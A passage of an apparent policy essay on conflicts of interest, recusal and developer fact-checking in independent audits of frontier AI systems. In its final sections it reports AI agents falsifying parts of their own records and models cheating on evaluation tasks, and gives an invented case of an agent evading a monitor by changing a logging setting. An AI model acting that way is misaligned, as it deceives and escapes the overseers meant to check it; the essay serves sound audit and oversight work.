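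Staufer and colleagues also scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, giving 2 for comprehensive information on a topic, 1 for minimal and 0 for none. Integrity got the lowest average of any topic, 0.15 out of 2. Three reports scored 1, all of them developers' own papers, two from Google and one from Cohere. The other 17 scored 0, including those by METR, Apollo Research and the British government's institute. Only 3 of the 20 reports gave the auditors' background, while 12 gave some account of their expertise.

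These scores measure reporting, not conduct, so an auditor that never mentioned conflicts would get a 0 whether it had many or none. All 20 reports also predate AEF-1, so practice may have improved since. Still, when the field had no agreed form for disclosure, even the groups that took independence seriously mostly did not report how a developer had selected or paid them.

A voluntary form may not fix this. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluation Cards* that evaluators have not widely adopted documentation they must fill in by hand. Their system collects published data automatically and covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, or standard tests. One field records whether a result comes from the developer, a third party or a collaboration, which is useful because only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. But the system can't collect information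 about payments that nobody has disclosed, and its third-party label is the same whether the evaluator worked for free or for a large fee.

### The FrontierMath case

The FrontierMath benchmark shows what can go wrong when disclosure comes late. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024 as a set of hundreds of new, unpublished mathematics problems, with contributions from more than 60 mathematicians. Many of the problems would take a specialist hours or days, and the best models at the time solved fewer than 2%.

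On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems in Epoch's benchmark. The same day, Epoch updated its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its support, which earlier versions had not mentioned. Many readers learned of the connection only in January 2025, when someone complained on the forum LessWrong that Epoch had not been open about the funding and that many people who worked on the problems had not known of it.

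Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that this was a mistake. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, but it had not done so systematically and had not named the lab.

OpenAI's access to the problems was an issue as well as its money. It had commissioned 300 of them, owned them and had access to most of the solutions, so it could have trained a model on the answers. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to, but outsiders had no way to check.

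Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to be open with the public about such arrangements. It also set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. The promise improves disclosure, but only the reserved problems remove part of the conflict and let an outsider test whether a high score is genuine, by checking whether the model does much worse on them.

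When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10% on Epoch's own test. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems, so the result is not evidence of cheating. But the late disclosure had made innocent explanations harder to believe, which hurt OpenAI as well as Epoch.

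The late disclosure hurt the contributors most. A reader who learns about the funding in January can still revise her opinion of a December score, but a mathematician who would have refused to write problems for OpenAI cannot withdraw the ones she has already contributed. A disclosure rule must therefore require disclosure before people commit themselves, and it must override any contract that keeps the interest secret. AEF-1's conditions are written in the past tense, which suits a checklist in a finished report but does little to help people who must decide beforehand whether to take part.

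### When disclosure makes advice worse

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore challenged the assumption made so far, that disclosure may achieve too little but does no harm. (Moore also ran the experiments on auditors' unconscious bias.) In their experiment, 147 students each played either an estimator or an adviser. Estimators saw six jars of coins briefly and from a distance, guessed the value of the coins, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could examine the jars closely and knew a range that contained the true value. Each adviser sent an estimator a suggested figure.

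Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, while others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when it was high. Half of the conflicted pairs had disclosure, meaning that the estimator learned how the adviser was paid and the adviser knew in advance that this would happen.

| What the adviser earned money for | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
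| A high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' figures by another $4. It also made the estimators more sceptical, and their guesses were on average $6.02 below the advice, compared with $3.35 without disclosure. But this extra discount of $2.67 did not make up for the extra $4 of exaggeration. With disclosure, estimators earned less and advisers earned more.

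Cain, Loewenstein and Moore offered two explanations for why disclosing a conflict can lead advisers to exaggerate more. The first is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect the other person to discount it. The second is moral licensing, in which advisers feel freer to exaggerate because they have given fair warning. Both could happen in an audit. In a case of moral licensing, an auditor who has disclosed a large fee may feel that readers who take the verdict at face value are responsible if it misleads them.

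The experiment differed from a real audit, however, because its advisers were anonymous, could not refuse the conflict, and had no professional standards or reputation to protect. Later studies suggest that these conditions matter. In 2009, Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found that disclosure helped to reduce biased advice when recipients could also punish the adviser. In 2014, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to take on a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. An AI auditor often has that choice, since it can decline a consulting contract or sell its shares before an audit begins.

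Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in 2013 that disclosing a conflict can put pressure on people to follow advice even though they trust it less, because refusing it seems like accusing the adviser of bias. The pressure eased when a third party made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. Most readers of an AI audit do not know the auditor and feel no such pressure, but an official who meets the same few evaluators every month may well feel it.

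Even expert readers may do nothing with a disclosure. In a randomised trial of 1,480 manuscripts and 838 reviewers, which Leslie John and colleagues published in 2019, a medical journal showed authors' conflict-of-interest statements to some reviewers but not others. On a five-point scale, reviewers who saw the statements rated the manuscripts 2.74 on average, against 2.70 for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Manuscripts with a declared conflict did not get significantly lower ratings either. Some reviewers may have reasonably judged that the methods were sound regardless of who paid. But these reviewers were specialists with the full manuscript, and a customer who reads a summary of a confidential AI audit has much less to go on.

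For AI auditing, this evidence favours early disclosure to someone who can act on it. A public register that lists an auditor's fees, shareholdings and other ties before work starts gives the auditor a reason to drop any it can do without. Someone other than the auditor should run the register and have the power to refuse an auditor whose remaining conflicts are too large. Disclosing the same ties at the end of a finished report does much less, because by then the auditor has earned the money and readers have no other report to use.

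## When an individual auditor must step aside

When an auditing organisation learns that one of its auditors has a conflict of interest, it can remove that person, which is called recusal, and continue the audit. If one tester in a team of six owns shares in the developer, the organisation can take her off the job and let the other five carry on.

Under full recusal, the auditor stays out of the entire engagement, including drafts and informal discussion of results. Recusal can also cover a single topic, so someone who helped a developer build its bioweapons filter would stay out of tests of that filter but could still test whether the model deceives its operators. The mildest form, which the American heart associations use on their guideline panels, lets the person speak but not vote.

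Audit teams rarely vote, so the nearest equivalent to taking away a conflicted person's vote is to let her explain how the developer's systems work while others choose the tests, grade the failures and write the conclusions. The team keeps her knowledge, which may be why it wanted her. But she also keeps a lot of influence, because colleagues who respect her may be swayed if she tells them informally that a failure is trivial.

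### Selling and waiting

An auditor who owns shares in the developer can remove the conflict by selling them, and then she doesn't need to step aside. This doesn't work for friendships, past jobs or family ties, which can't be sold. The sale also has to happen before the engagement, because an auditor who sells shares in a listed developer after seeing its confidential test results may be breaking insider-trading law. If she inherits shares partway through the engagement, she should step aside instead of selling them.

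Giving the shares to a relative does little to resolve the conflict of interest. Bak-Coleman mocks AEF-1 with an invented evaluator, Raggedy Andy, who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company, and sets up an organisation to evaluate it.

A cooling-off period gives old loyalties time to weaken, but it does nothing about shares. Someone who left a developer five years ago and still holds $2 million of its stock has a large conflict of interest, even though any normal cooling-off period would have ended.

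### What a recusal rule has to settle

The hardest choice is which ties should require an auditor to step aside. Transluce has one of the clearer policies. At a minimum, it recuses anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, from evaluating that developer's systems. Staff must also report other potential conflicts, and Transluce can then recuse them or review their work more closely. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) commits the group to recusing anyone it considers to have a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation. In the short public statement of its policy, METR promises to mitigate conflicts where possible and disclose the rest.

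A job offer can matter more than shares, but neither Transluce's minimum nor Apollo's norm expressly covers one. Bak-Coleman's Andy gets an offer that would quadruple his salary. Suppose his pay would rise from $200,000 to $800,000 a year, and he thinks a harsh report would lower his chance of getting the job by 10 percentage points. Counting only the first year's pay, a softer report is worth 0.1 × $600,000 = $60,000 to him. A shareholder would need $1.2 million of stock to lose that much from a 5% fall in its price.

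A rule should also say how large a tie must be before an auditor has to step aside. Transluce's policy gives no figure for "significant". The SEC's rule for financial auditors bars any direct shareholding by a member of the audit team. American federal ethics rules, which bind the government employees who test models at CAISI, let an official work on a matter involving a listed company if she, her spouse and her minor children together own no more than $15,000 of its shares. Zero seems the better limit for people who test a single developer, because it is easy to check and someone with $500 of shares can sell them at little cost.

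Most rules make an exception for diversified funds, since almost anyone with a pension owns a little of every large company. The exception becomes riskier as AI companies make up more of the stock market. If a developer made up 5% of a fund, an auditor with $600,000 in that fund would indirectly own $30,000 of the developer, twice the federal limit for direct holdings. But she couldn't easily avoid this, and a fall in the developer's shares would barely affect her retirement.

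Look-back periods depend on whether a rule requires disclosure or recusal. Medical journals ask authors to disclose ties from the past three or four years. Recusal rules usually cover about one year, presumably because removing someone is more disruptive than disclosing her ties. Transluce's minimum applies only to people who work for the developer now, and New York City's definition of an independent auditor of hiring tools likewise covers only employment during the audit.

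The best-known cooling-off rule, Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, covers moves from the auditor to the client. A firm may not audit a public company if the company's chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accountant worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the current audit began. Auditors may still take these jobs, but their old firm then loses the client, which gives it a reason to care where its staff go.

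If an AI version of this rule covered every engineering job, a developer could get rid of a troublesome auditor by hiring one of its testers. Congress avoided most of that danger by limiting its rule to a few top posts. An alternative is to make auditors promise not to join the developer for a year, but California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce most contracts that limit where people may work.

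When a client's employee joins the audit firm, the SEC bars her from any audit that covers a period when she worked for the client, rather than for a fixed number of months. Applied to AI, the rule would bar a developer's former employee from auditing any model it trained, or safety decision it made, while she was on its staff. That could keep her off a new model for only a few months, but off the developer's older monitoring system for years.

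Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods both before and after an audit. The wait beforehand weakens old loyalties and makes people less likely to review their own work. Waiting afterward makes it harder for the developer to reward a friendly auditor with a job, though the developer can still do so a year later.

### Family, friends and who decides

Transluce counts financial interests held through a spouse, spousal equivalent or dependant, which matches the SEC's definition of immediate family. This list is clear and easy to follow, but it leaves out Andy's sister, as well as flatmates and best friends.

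METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) credits METR for its candour but thinks the disclosure understates the problem. Financial auditors would generally have a conflict if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Gyges argues that by this standard METR as a whole would probably have to recuse itself.

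This is a serious objection, because individual recusal works only if unconflicted colleagues can take over, and they can't if the whole office shares the tie. But sharing a building with someone is very different from being their former partner, and a rule that treated the two alike would exclude nearly everyone who knows the field. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder, has a similar problem, because the staff who investigate grants are often close to the people who apply for them. It requires those staff to disclose certain close relationships. An audit organization could also require disclosure, and recuse anyone with a partner, former partner, housemate or close friend among the people whose work the team is judging. Ordinary acquaintances would only need to be disclosed.

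Someone other than the auditor should decide whether a friendship is close enough to require recusal. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* requires researchers to disclose certain interests, and the university then decides whether there is a conflict. That decision can involve a conflict-of-interest officer, a committee and a vice president. The policy also states that a conflict implies no wrongdoing and need not stop the research. An auditor's policy should include a similar statement, because it makes it easier for people to come forward.

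A nonprofit with 30 staff can't easily copy MIT's structure. Its director may have to decide whether a friend should step aside two weeks before a deadline, with no replacement available. A board member without ties to the developer would be a better judge, or the nonprofit could ask another evaluation group to decide.

### Conflicts that appear midway

A tester may start an audit without a conflict and acquire one partway through, for example when her partner gets a job at the developer or one of its recruiters calls her. Within a day or two, she should tell whoever decides on conflicts, and she should stop work until they answer. If she has to leave, a colleague should redo the important judgements she made after the conflict began, but her earlier work can usually stand.

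Job offers need an additional rule because the developer controls when they arrive. If any approach led to recusal, a developer could remove its most effective critic by offering her a job. The federal ethics rules sensibly let an official carry on if she immediately turns down an unsolicited approach. Any other answer counts as seeking employment, and she must then stay out of matters that affect the company until the talks are over. An audit contract could also forbid the developer to approach team members about jobs before the report is out.

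### The evaluator in job talks with Anthropic

The most disputed case so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team worked at the company for more than eleven weeks and held about fifteen staff interviews. One team member was in talks with Anthropic about a job, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague who had no such conflict to review that person's work.

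Bak-Coleman sees the case as an example of the loophole in AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment. He argues that an ordinary conflict-of-interest policy would have required disclosure or recusal. METR did disclose the talks, which leaves open whether the evaluator should have stepped aside.

It isn't obvious which way the offer would have biased the evaluator. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome news that its research was speeding up, while regulators and people who fear runaway AI progress might not. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic could therefore have guessed wrong about which number the company wanted.

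The case for recusal doesn't depend on knowing the direction of any bias. Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence, so readers had to rely heavily on the team's judgement. METR's remedy was limited. A reviewer checking the analysis of an interview can't easily notice a question that the interviewer decided not to ask. Turning down the offer removed the evaluator's future interest in pleasing Anthropic, but it didn't change anything the evaluator had done while the offer was open.

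The team's small size, about two and a half full-time people, weighed against recusal. If the evaluator worked on the assessment full time, recusal would have removed 40% of the staff, and a replacement would have had to learn Anthropic's systems from scratch. METR may reasonably have thought that a complete assessment with a reviewed conflict was more useful than a less thorough one with no conflict.

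Both problems were avoidable if the talks could have waited until the report was out. A rule that makes staff choose between job talks with the developer and staying on the team would usually delay the talks until then. The accountants' international code comes close to such a rule. It requires audit team members to tell their firm when they enter employment negotiations with a client. The firm then considers removing them from the team or, as METR chose to do, having someone review the significant judgements they have already made.

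### People who had worked for OpenAI

Bak-Coleman's other staffing examples concern past work. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI and joined METR, and wrote about the move in September 2025. About eight months later, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which evaluated OpenAI among others, credited him under "Evaluations and infrastructure". The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his old job, although AEF-1's general duty of disclosure arguably covers one that recent.

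Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could persuade people, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o lists him as a contributor. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated how models, including GPT-4o, behave in conversations about mental health.

Bak-Coleman doesn't show that either man's work was biased. Cunningham's old employer was under evaluation, so his possible conflicts include loyalty to former colleagues and any shares he kept. A former employee who left unhappy can also be biased against the company. Hewitt may have been reviewing his own work, depending on how much the two projects overlapped. Recusal from one topic would fit his case well. He could judge how GPT-4o talks to a distressed user while somebody else judged any finding about persuasion.

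The existing rules would have treated the job talks and a recent departure from OpenAI quite differently. The table assumes that the former employee kept no shares.

| Rule | Evaluator in job talks | Employee who left eight months ago |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Disclosure | Disclosure if relevant, but no specific question |
| Transluce's policy | A report to Transluce, then recusal or extra scrutiny if it sees a conflict | The same |
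| Apollo Research's norms | Recusal if Apollo considers the offer a financial interest | No automatic recusal |
| Rules for financial auditors | Notice to the firm, then removal or review | Recusal from audits that cover the time at the client |
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 206 | No effect unless the evaluator took a top post | No effect, because it covers moves to the client |
| US federal ethics rules | Recusal until the talks end | Usually recusal for a year, unless the agency allows the work |

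The rules for AI evaluators leave more to the organisation's discretion in both cases. There is some reason for flexibility in a young field, but the organisation using that discretion is often short of staff and has promised to deliver a report.

### Who is left in a team of six

A common objection to strict recusal is that it would leave few qualified auditors, because many people who understand frontier models learned about them at a frontier developer that paid them partly in shares. A hypothetical team of six helps show how far this is true.

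| Person | Tie | Financial rule | One-year rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingrid | Her pension fund holds $3,000 of the developer's shares | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Marcus | Left the developer three years ago and still owns $400,000 of its shares | Off | Off | Off |
| Esther | Left the developer eight months ago and sold her shares | Stays | Off | Off |
| Joel | Is discussing a job with the developer | Stays | Off | Off |
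| Dmitri | His brother works there and owns $1 million of its shares | Stays | Stays | Off |
| Wen | Owns $50,000 of a rival's shares | Stays | Stays | Off |

The financial rule is Transluce's minimum, and it excludes only Marcus. The one-year rule adds job talks and a cooling-off period, which leaves three people eligible. The strict rule also covers siblings and shares in rival developers, which leaves only Ingrid. Without the exception for diversified funds, she would have to step aside too.

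The table seems to support the objection because it assumes that nobody does anything about their ties. If the organisation announces the strict rule two months before the audit, Marcus and Wen can sell their shares and Joel can put off his talks until the report is out, which brings the team back to four. Esther can join once her year is up. Only Dmitri can't remove his tie by acting or waiting. He could audit a different developer if his brother owned no shares in that developer and the strict rule's ban on rivals' shares did not extend to siblings.

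Marcus bears most of the cost of selling his shares. He may owe a large tax bill, or have to give up shares that he believes will double in value. If the developer is a private company, it may not let him sell at all. He could then sign a binding pledge to give any later gain to a charity unconnected with AI. This would remove most of his financial interest, though he might still want his favourite charity to get more. An organisation that wants people like Marcus could also help with the cost of selling, since it would lose more by doing without them.

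Apollo Research's experience is some evidence that a strict rule on financial interests is workable. Its norm states no minimum size for a financial interest, and Apollo still found six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. But Apollo decides what counts as a financial interest. It is also one of the larger specialist groups, and a smaller nonprofit might lose its only biologist under the same rule.

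The ban on owning shares in rivals excludes more auditors than any other part of the strict rule. Suppose a field has 100 specialists, and 60 of them own shares in one of four frontier developers, 15 in each. If the rule covers only shares in the company under audit, 85 people are eligible for each audit. If it also covers rivals, the same 40 people are eligible for every audit. A small holding in a rival also creates a much weaker incentive to skew findings than shares in the audited company, since a critical report on one developer might raise another's share price only slightly, or lower it by alarming people about AI in general. It would make more sense to recuse people only for large stakes in rivals and require them to disclose smaller ones.

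If recusal still leaves a gap in the audit team, the organisation can bring in someone from outside. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia for auditors that lack some of the necessary expertise, and the same arrangements would work when an auditor's own expert has a conflict of interest. Conflicted people can also help the team without judging anything. Esther could spend a day explaining how the developer stores its test results, with a note of the meeting kept on file, and then leave the audit to the team.

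### When the developer approves the team

So far the auditor has decided who steps aside, but in Transluce's pilot OpenAI can also reject staff over conflicts of interest. A developer would be right to object to a tester who was negotiating with a rival or had bet that the developer's shares would fall.

Almost any critic can look conflicted. A former employee who resigned over safety has a history with the company. A researcher who signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development has a public position to defend. Someone who has published three harsh papers about a model would be embarrassed to find no problems in a later version. If the developer is allowed to treat all of these as conflicts, the remaining auditors will mostly be people who have never said anything it disliked, and it can still describe the team as more independent.

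A stricter rule can make this worse. Cooling-off periods apply to people who have just left the developer, who know the most about what it is doing now. Some of them left because they were worried. A two-year bar would exclude the developer's best-informed critics along with its friends, and the developer might welcome that trade-off.

Under the definition of a conflict, a short position in the developer's shares, a pending lawsuit against it or a paid job with a rival is a secondary interest. The belief that a developer is reckless is an opinion about the question under audit and does not count as one. The organisation should treat that opinion as it would an enthusiast's, by putting people who disagree on the same team and having them write down in advance what result would change their minds. When a developer objects to a critic, a useful check is whether it would exclude a friendly person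 on the same ground. If it rejects a critic for having left eight months ago, it must also reject an admirer who left at the same time.

A fair procedure matters as much as the definition, because without one the developer will apply the definition itself. The contract should list the grounds for rejection before anybody proposes a name. The auditor should decide on conflicts of interest, and the developer should be able to veto people only for security or confidentiality, with a written reason. If the developer doesn't answer within a few days, the person should count as approved, since a two-week wait would use up a third of a six-week pilot.

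Disagreements about recusal should go to someone outside both the company and its foundation. Brundage and colleagues' proposed "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit with the power to withdraw accreditation, could settle them. It could review a person's employment history and shareholdings in confidence, which is fairer to the person than arguing about them in public.

The auditor should then publish how many people it proposed, how many the developer rejected and on what grounds, without naming anyone. Transluce already plans to report the access requests that OpenAI declines, and OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Extending both practices to staffing would take little extra work. One rejection in six might be routine, but if a developer turned down four people and all four had criticised it, readers could suspect that it was screening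 out critics. They could also compare the developer's record with the AI Evaluator Forum letter, whose signatories want developers to bring in evaluators with differing viewpoints.

None of this would catch an auditor that avoids proposing critics because it expects the developer to reject them. The published count would then show no rejections. The best protection is for the auditor to choose its team before it knows which developer it will assess, which is possible when a fund or public body assigns the work. When the developer hires the auditor directly, the auditor can at least publish the names of its usual specialists, so that outsiders notice if the one known for harsh findings is left off the team.

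## The developer's right to correct factual errors

Even a well-chosen audit team will probably make mistakes in its draft. A factual-accuracy review gives the developer a chance to point them out before publication, but no power over the conclusions.

AI tests go wrong in many ordinary ways. A task may be impossible because a file is missing, or a scoring program may reject a correct answer. Evaluators often use one model to grade another, and the AAIMES Network, an international network of government AI institutes, warns in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that such a grader can systematically misclassify refusals. The errors can be large. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers threw out the tasks on which the model had cheated, according to OpenAI's *A shared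 playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

METR caught that error itself, but some errors are visible only to the developer, because it holds records that the auditor has never seen. In an early draft of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, the investigators warned that their transcripts seemed to cover only a minority of what the AI agents had done. They had searched for the agent behind each of 15 messages about the attack and found it in only 3 cases. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found it in 6. OpenAI also ran a larger check, which put the coverage at roughly 30%. The investigators had undercounted, but they were right that their transcripts missed most of the agents' activity.

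OpenAI then invited them back and shared about 1,200 more transcripts, some of which they already had. With these they found that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records, so the developer's comments made the report more alarming as well as more accurate.

The right to correct factual errors is fair to the developer, but readers have at least as much at stake. A hospital that reads a false finding about one model may switch to a worse one. The developer can also use one mistake in the report to dismiss the findings that are true.

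### The case against a private preview

The main objection to a preview is that it lets the developer pressure the auditor while the auditor can still soften findings without anyone else knowing. An auditor who hopes to test the developer's next model may read a comment from the developer such as "we were surprised by the tone" as a warning, and change "serious" to "notable" before publication.

The same investigation provides some evidence for this worry. Besides correcting errors, METR changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. It admits that its judgement calls during drafting took account of its relationships with companies and the risk that developers would stop inviting outsiders to investigate. It stands by its substantive conclusions. An appendix gives the dates of the feedback rounds (12, 20 and 24 August), but readers can't tell from these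 which passages became milder.

An auditor could avoid this by publishing first and correcting later. SecureBio promises to publish errata when it discovers errors or changes its opinion, and every auditor should do the same. But a correction usually reaches fewer people than the original claim. SecureBio also shows developers its reports before publication so that they can flag confidential business information, as most auditors who handle trade secrets have to do. Once the developer has the draft, a ban on factual comments would stop it from pointing out errors but would not stop it from pressuring the auditor.

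A developer has a reason to point out only the errors that make its model look worse, so a report can become less accurate even when every correction is right. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 of 100 test conversations. The auditor wrongly counts 4 harmless conversations as failures and overlooks 4 real failures, so the draft gives the correct total by luck. The developer points out only the 4 harmless conversations. The auditor rightly accepts the corrections, and the report now gives the total as 16 instead of 20.

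When the developer corrects an error, the auditor can reduce this bias by checking for the same type of error in the results that favoured the developer. The contract can also require the developer to report errors in its favour as well as those against it, though it would be hard to prove that the developer had noticed an error and not reported it.

The objection is therefore a good reason to avoid informal previews that involve phone calls and repeated rounds of edits. It is weaker when the developer must comment in writing and readers can see what changed.

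### Four kinds of comment

Developers' comments on a draft mostly fall into four kinds, which need different treatment.

| Kind of comment | Example | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Error of fact | "You tested version 3.1, not 3.2." | Check the evidence and correct the text if the developer is right |
| Dispute over interpretation | "A 4% failure rate is not a serious weakness." | Publish the objection as the developer's response |
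| Confidential or dangerous detail | "This paragraph explains how to get past our filter." | Consider redaction, under terms that the contract sets separately |
| News of a fix | "We repaired this last week." | Add the news without deleting the finding |

In practice, a dispute is about fact if the developer and the auditor could both name a record or measurement that would settle it. That includes a dispute over which version the auditor tested, which an access log can settle, but not one over whether a 4% result is serious.

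Many developer comments mix factual corrections with judgements. For example, Charnock and colleagues expect auditors to face pressure to leave out near misses because nobody came to harm. The auditor should include the fact that nobody came to harm. Whether to report the incident at all is a judgement, and a near miss can reveal an important weakness.

Sometimes the developer's interpretation is better than the auditor's. Brundage and colleagues would let companies supply missing context and respond to preliminary conclusions. An auditor who hears a good argument should be free to change its mind, but it should record this as a change of judgement, not a factual correction, so that readers can tell whether it fixed a wrong date or softened a verdict.

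Developers are most tempted to delete findings about flaws they have fixed before publication. During METR's pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, the team found a bug that left agents unmonitored if other agents had started them. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. Readers should know about this good response, but also that Anthropic's own staff had missed the bug. If a quick repair were enough to remove a finding, a developer that tested carelessly but fixed bugs quickly would appear to have no flaws.

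A developer's claim to have fixed a problem is weaker evidence than a retest. Kalkar and colleagues want the auditor to state in advance what evidence would show that the problem is gone. The auditor would then retest and check whether the fix had broken anything else. If there is no time to retest, the auditor can attribute the claim to the developer in the report and state that nobody has verified it.

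### A procedure for the review

The following procedure keeps most of the benefit of a preview and makes pressure easier to see:

1. The contract sets a fixed window for comments, such as five working days, before anyone knows the findings. If the developer misses the deadline, the auditor publishes without its comments.
2. The auditor first sends the methods and results, and a day or two later the conclusions. The developer then has to check the facts before it knows exactly which ones the auditor relied on.
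3. One named person at the developer sends all comments in writing. Each comment identifies a passage and includes evidence. Nobody from the developer contacts individual testers about the draft, or discusses renewals or jobs with the auditor, until the report is out.
4. The auditor alone decides what to change. Someone who did not write the disputed passage checks the evidence.
5. The auditor keeps a log of every comment, its decision and its reason, and publishes the log with the report.
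6. The developer gets one more day to check the changed passages for new errors, but cannot reopen the rest.
7. The developer may write a reply of an agreed length, which the auditor publishes unedited unless it contains confidential or dangerous material.

The five-day deadline is a guess, but some evidence suggests that a developer can do a lot in that time. METR submitted its revised Hugging Face report on the night of 7 August, and OpenAI returned its comments, including the larger check of the transcripts, on 12 August. If a comment shows that the auditor needs to run more tests, the auditor can extend the deadline. The developer shouldn't have that power, because it could delay bad news past a product launch.

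Letting the auditor alone decide on corrections is the largest departure from some current contracts. OpenAI must approve publication for "both confidentiality and factual accuracy", so the company judges its own corrections. Developers can do without this power, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval.

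Change logs are also practical. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research, then updated its review when it expected Anthropic to revise the report. It published both versions, with an appendix on how they differ. OpenAI kept a similar log from the developer's side when outside assessors reviewed its methods for testing gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights. It recorded which recommendations it adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others.

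Some disputes will remain unresolved when the correction window closes. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration that doesn't significantly delay the audit. Kalkar and colleagues would send technical disputes to a panel of other licensed auditors who took no part in the original work, and would leave unresolved issues visible in the record. Either process could work, but it is safest after publication. Otherwise a developer can delay an unwelcome report by disputing it, even if the developer expects to lose.

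### One finding and five comments

Suppose an auditor tests a monitor that is meant to catch AI coding agents when they copy restricted files. (The example is invented.) The draft finding reads:

> We tried 200 times to have an agent copy restricted files. The monitor missed 46 of these attempts (23%). Staff took a median of 19 hours to review its alerts. An agent can avoid the monitor entirely by changing the LOG_ROUTE setting. The monitor is not adequate for agents that can reach restricted files.

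The developer sends five comments, and the auditor publishes this log of its decisions, with the name of the setting removed:

| Developer's comment | Kind | Auditor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor did flag 6 of the 46, but the alerts went to a second log (log attached) | Error of fact | Partly accepted: 4 of the 6 alerts are genuine. A check of the successes found 2 with the same kind of error, so the total is now 44 |
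| Staff review alerts within 4 hours (written policy attached) | Error of fact | Rejected: the time records show 19 hours. Target added |
| The monitor is adequate, because agents cannot send files outside the company | Interpretation | Conclusion kept, objection published, limit of the audit added |
| The name of the setting would help an attacker | Dangerous detail | Name removed |
| We fixed the setting on 3 June, so please delete the sentence | News of a fix | Finding kept, fix and retest added |

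The first comment needs the most work. In 2 of the 6 cases, the alerts in the second log are about something else the agent was doing, so only 4 cases change from missed to caught. The auditor therefore rechecks the 154 attempts it had counted as caught and finds 2 where the alert was also about something else. The number missed becomes 46 − 4 + 2 = 44. If the auditor had corrected only the cases the developer pointed out, it would have published 42. Neither number changes the conclusion, because with 200 attempts the uncertainty is about 6 percentage points either way.

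The second comment makes a common mistake. The policy is poor evidence of what staff did, because it only sets out what they should do. By sending it, the developer also showed the auditor that staff missed the policy's target by 15 hours.

The published finding reads:

> We made 200 attempts to have an agent copy restricted files. The monitor missed 44 of them (22%). Staff took a median of 19 hours to review its alerts, against a target of 4 hours. When we tested the monitor in May, an agent could avoid it entirely by changing one setting. The developer reports that it fixed this on 3 June, and the method failed in all 20 of our attempts on 5 June. The monitor is not adequate for agents that can reach restricted files. We did not test the separate barrier meant to stop files leaving the company.

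The developer's reply appears directly below it:

> We disagree with the conclusion. An agent that copies a restricted file still cannot send it outside the company, so the monitor is one of two safeguards.

A reader can now see that the two sides agree on nearly all the facts and that their disagreement depends largely on a barrier the auditor has not tested.

### When a correct point undoes the conclusion

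Some corrections are more serious. Suppose an auditor asks a model 100 questions about making biological weapons and gets dangerous answers to 62. The auditor concludes in the draft report that the developer's safeguards do not work. The developer then uses its access logs to show that the auditor had been using a test version with the safety filter switched off.

The auditor has to withdraw the conclusion, even if this looks like giving in. A milder conclusion, such as "the safeguards may be weak", would also be unsupported, because a test without the filter provides no evidence about the filter. The best remedy is to run the questions again with the filter on. If the model then gives 3 dangerous answers, the auditor should report that number. If there is no time for another test, the auditor should report that it could not assess the safeguards.

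The 62 answers still support the narrower claim that the model will give dangerous information to anyone who removes the filter, which matters if somebody steals the model. OpenAI recommends that evaluators specify which claim a test setup can support. Following that advice here preserves a true finding that a simple deletion would have lost.

A developer that supplies the wrong version for testing could keep quiet about the mistake if the result is good and reveal it only if the result is bad. The auditor can guard against this by having the developer confirm the setup in writing before the first test. If the setup still turns out to be wrong, the auditor should correct the report, because readers need accurate results. But it should also disclose that the developer had approved the setup, and the developer should pay for the new test.

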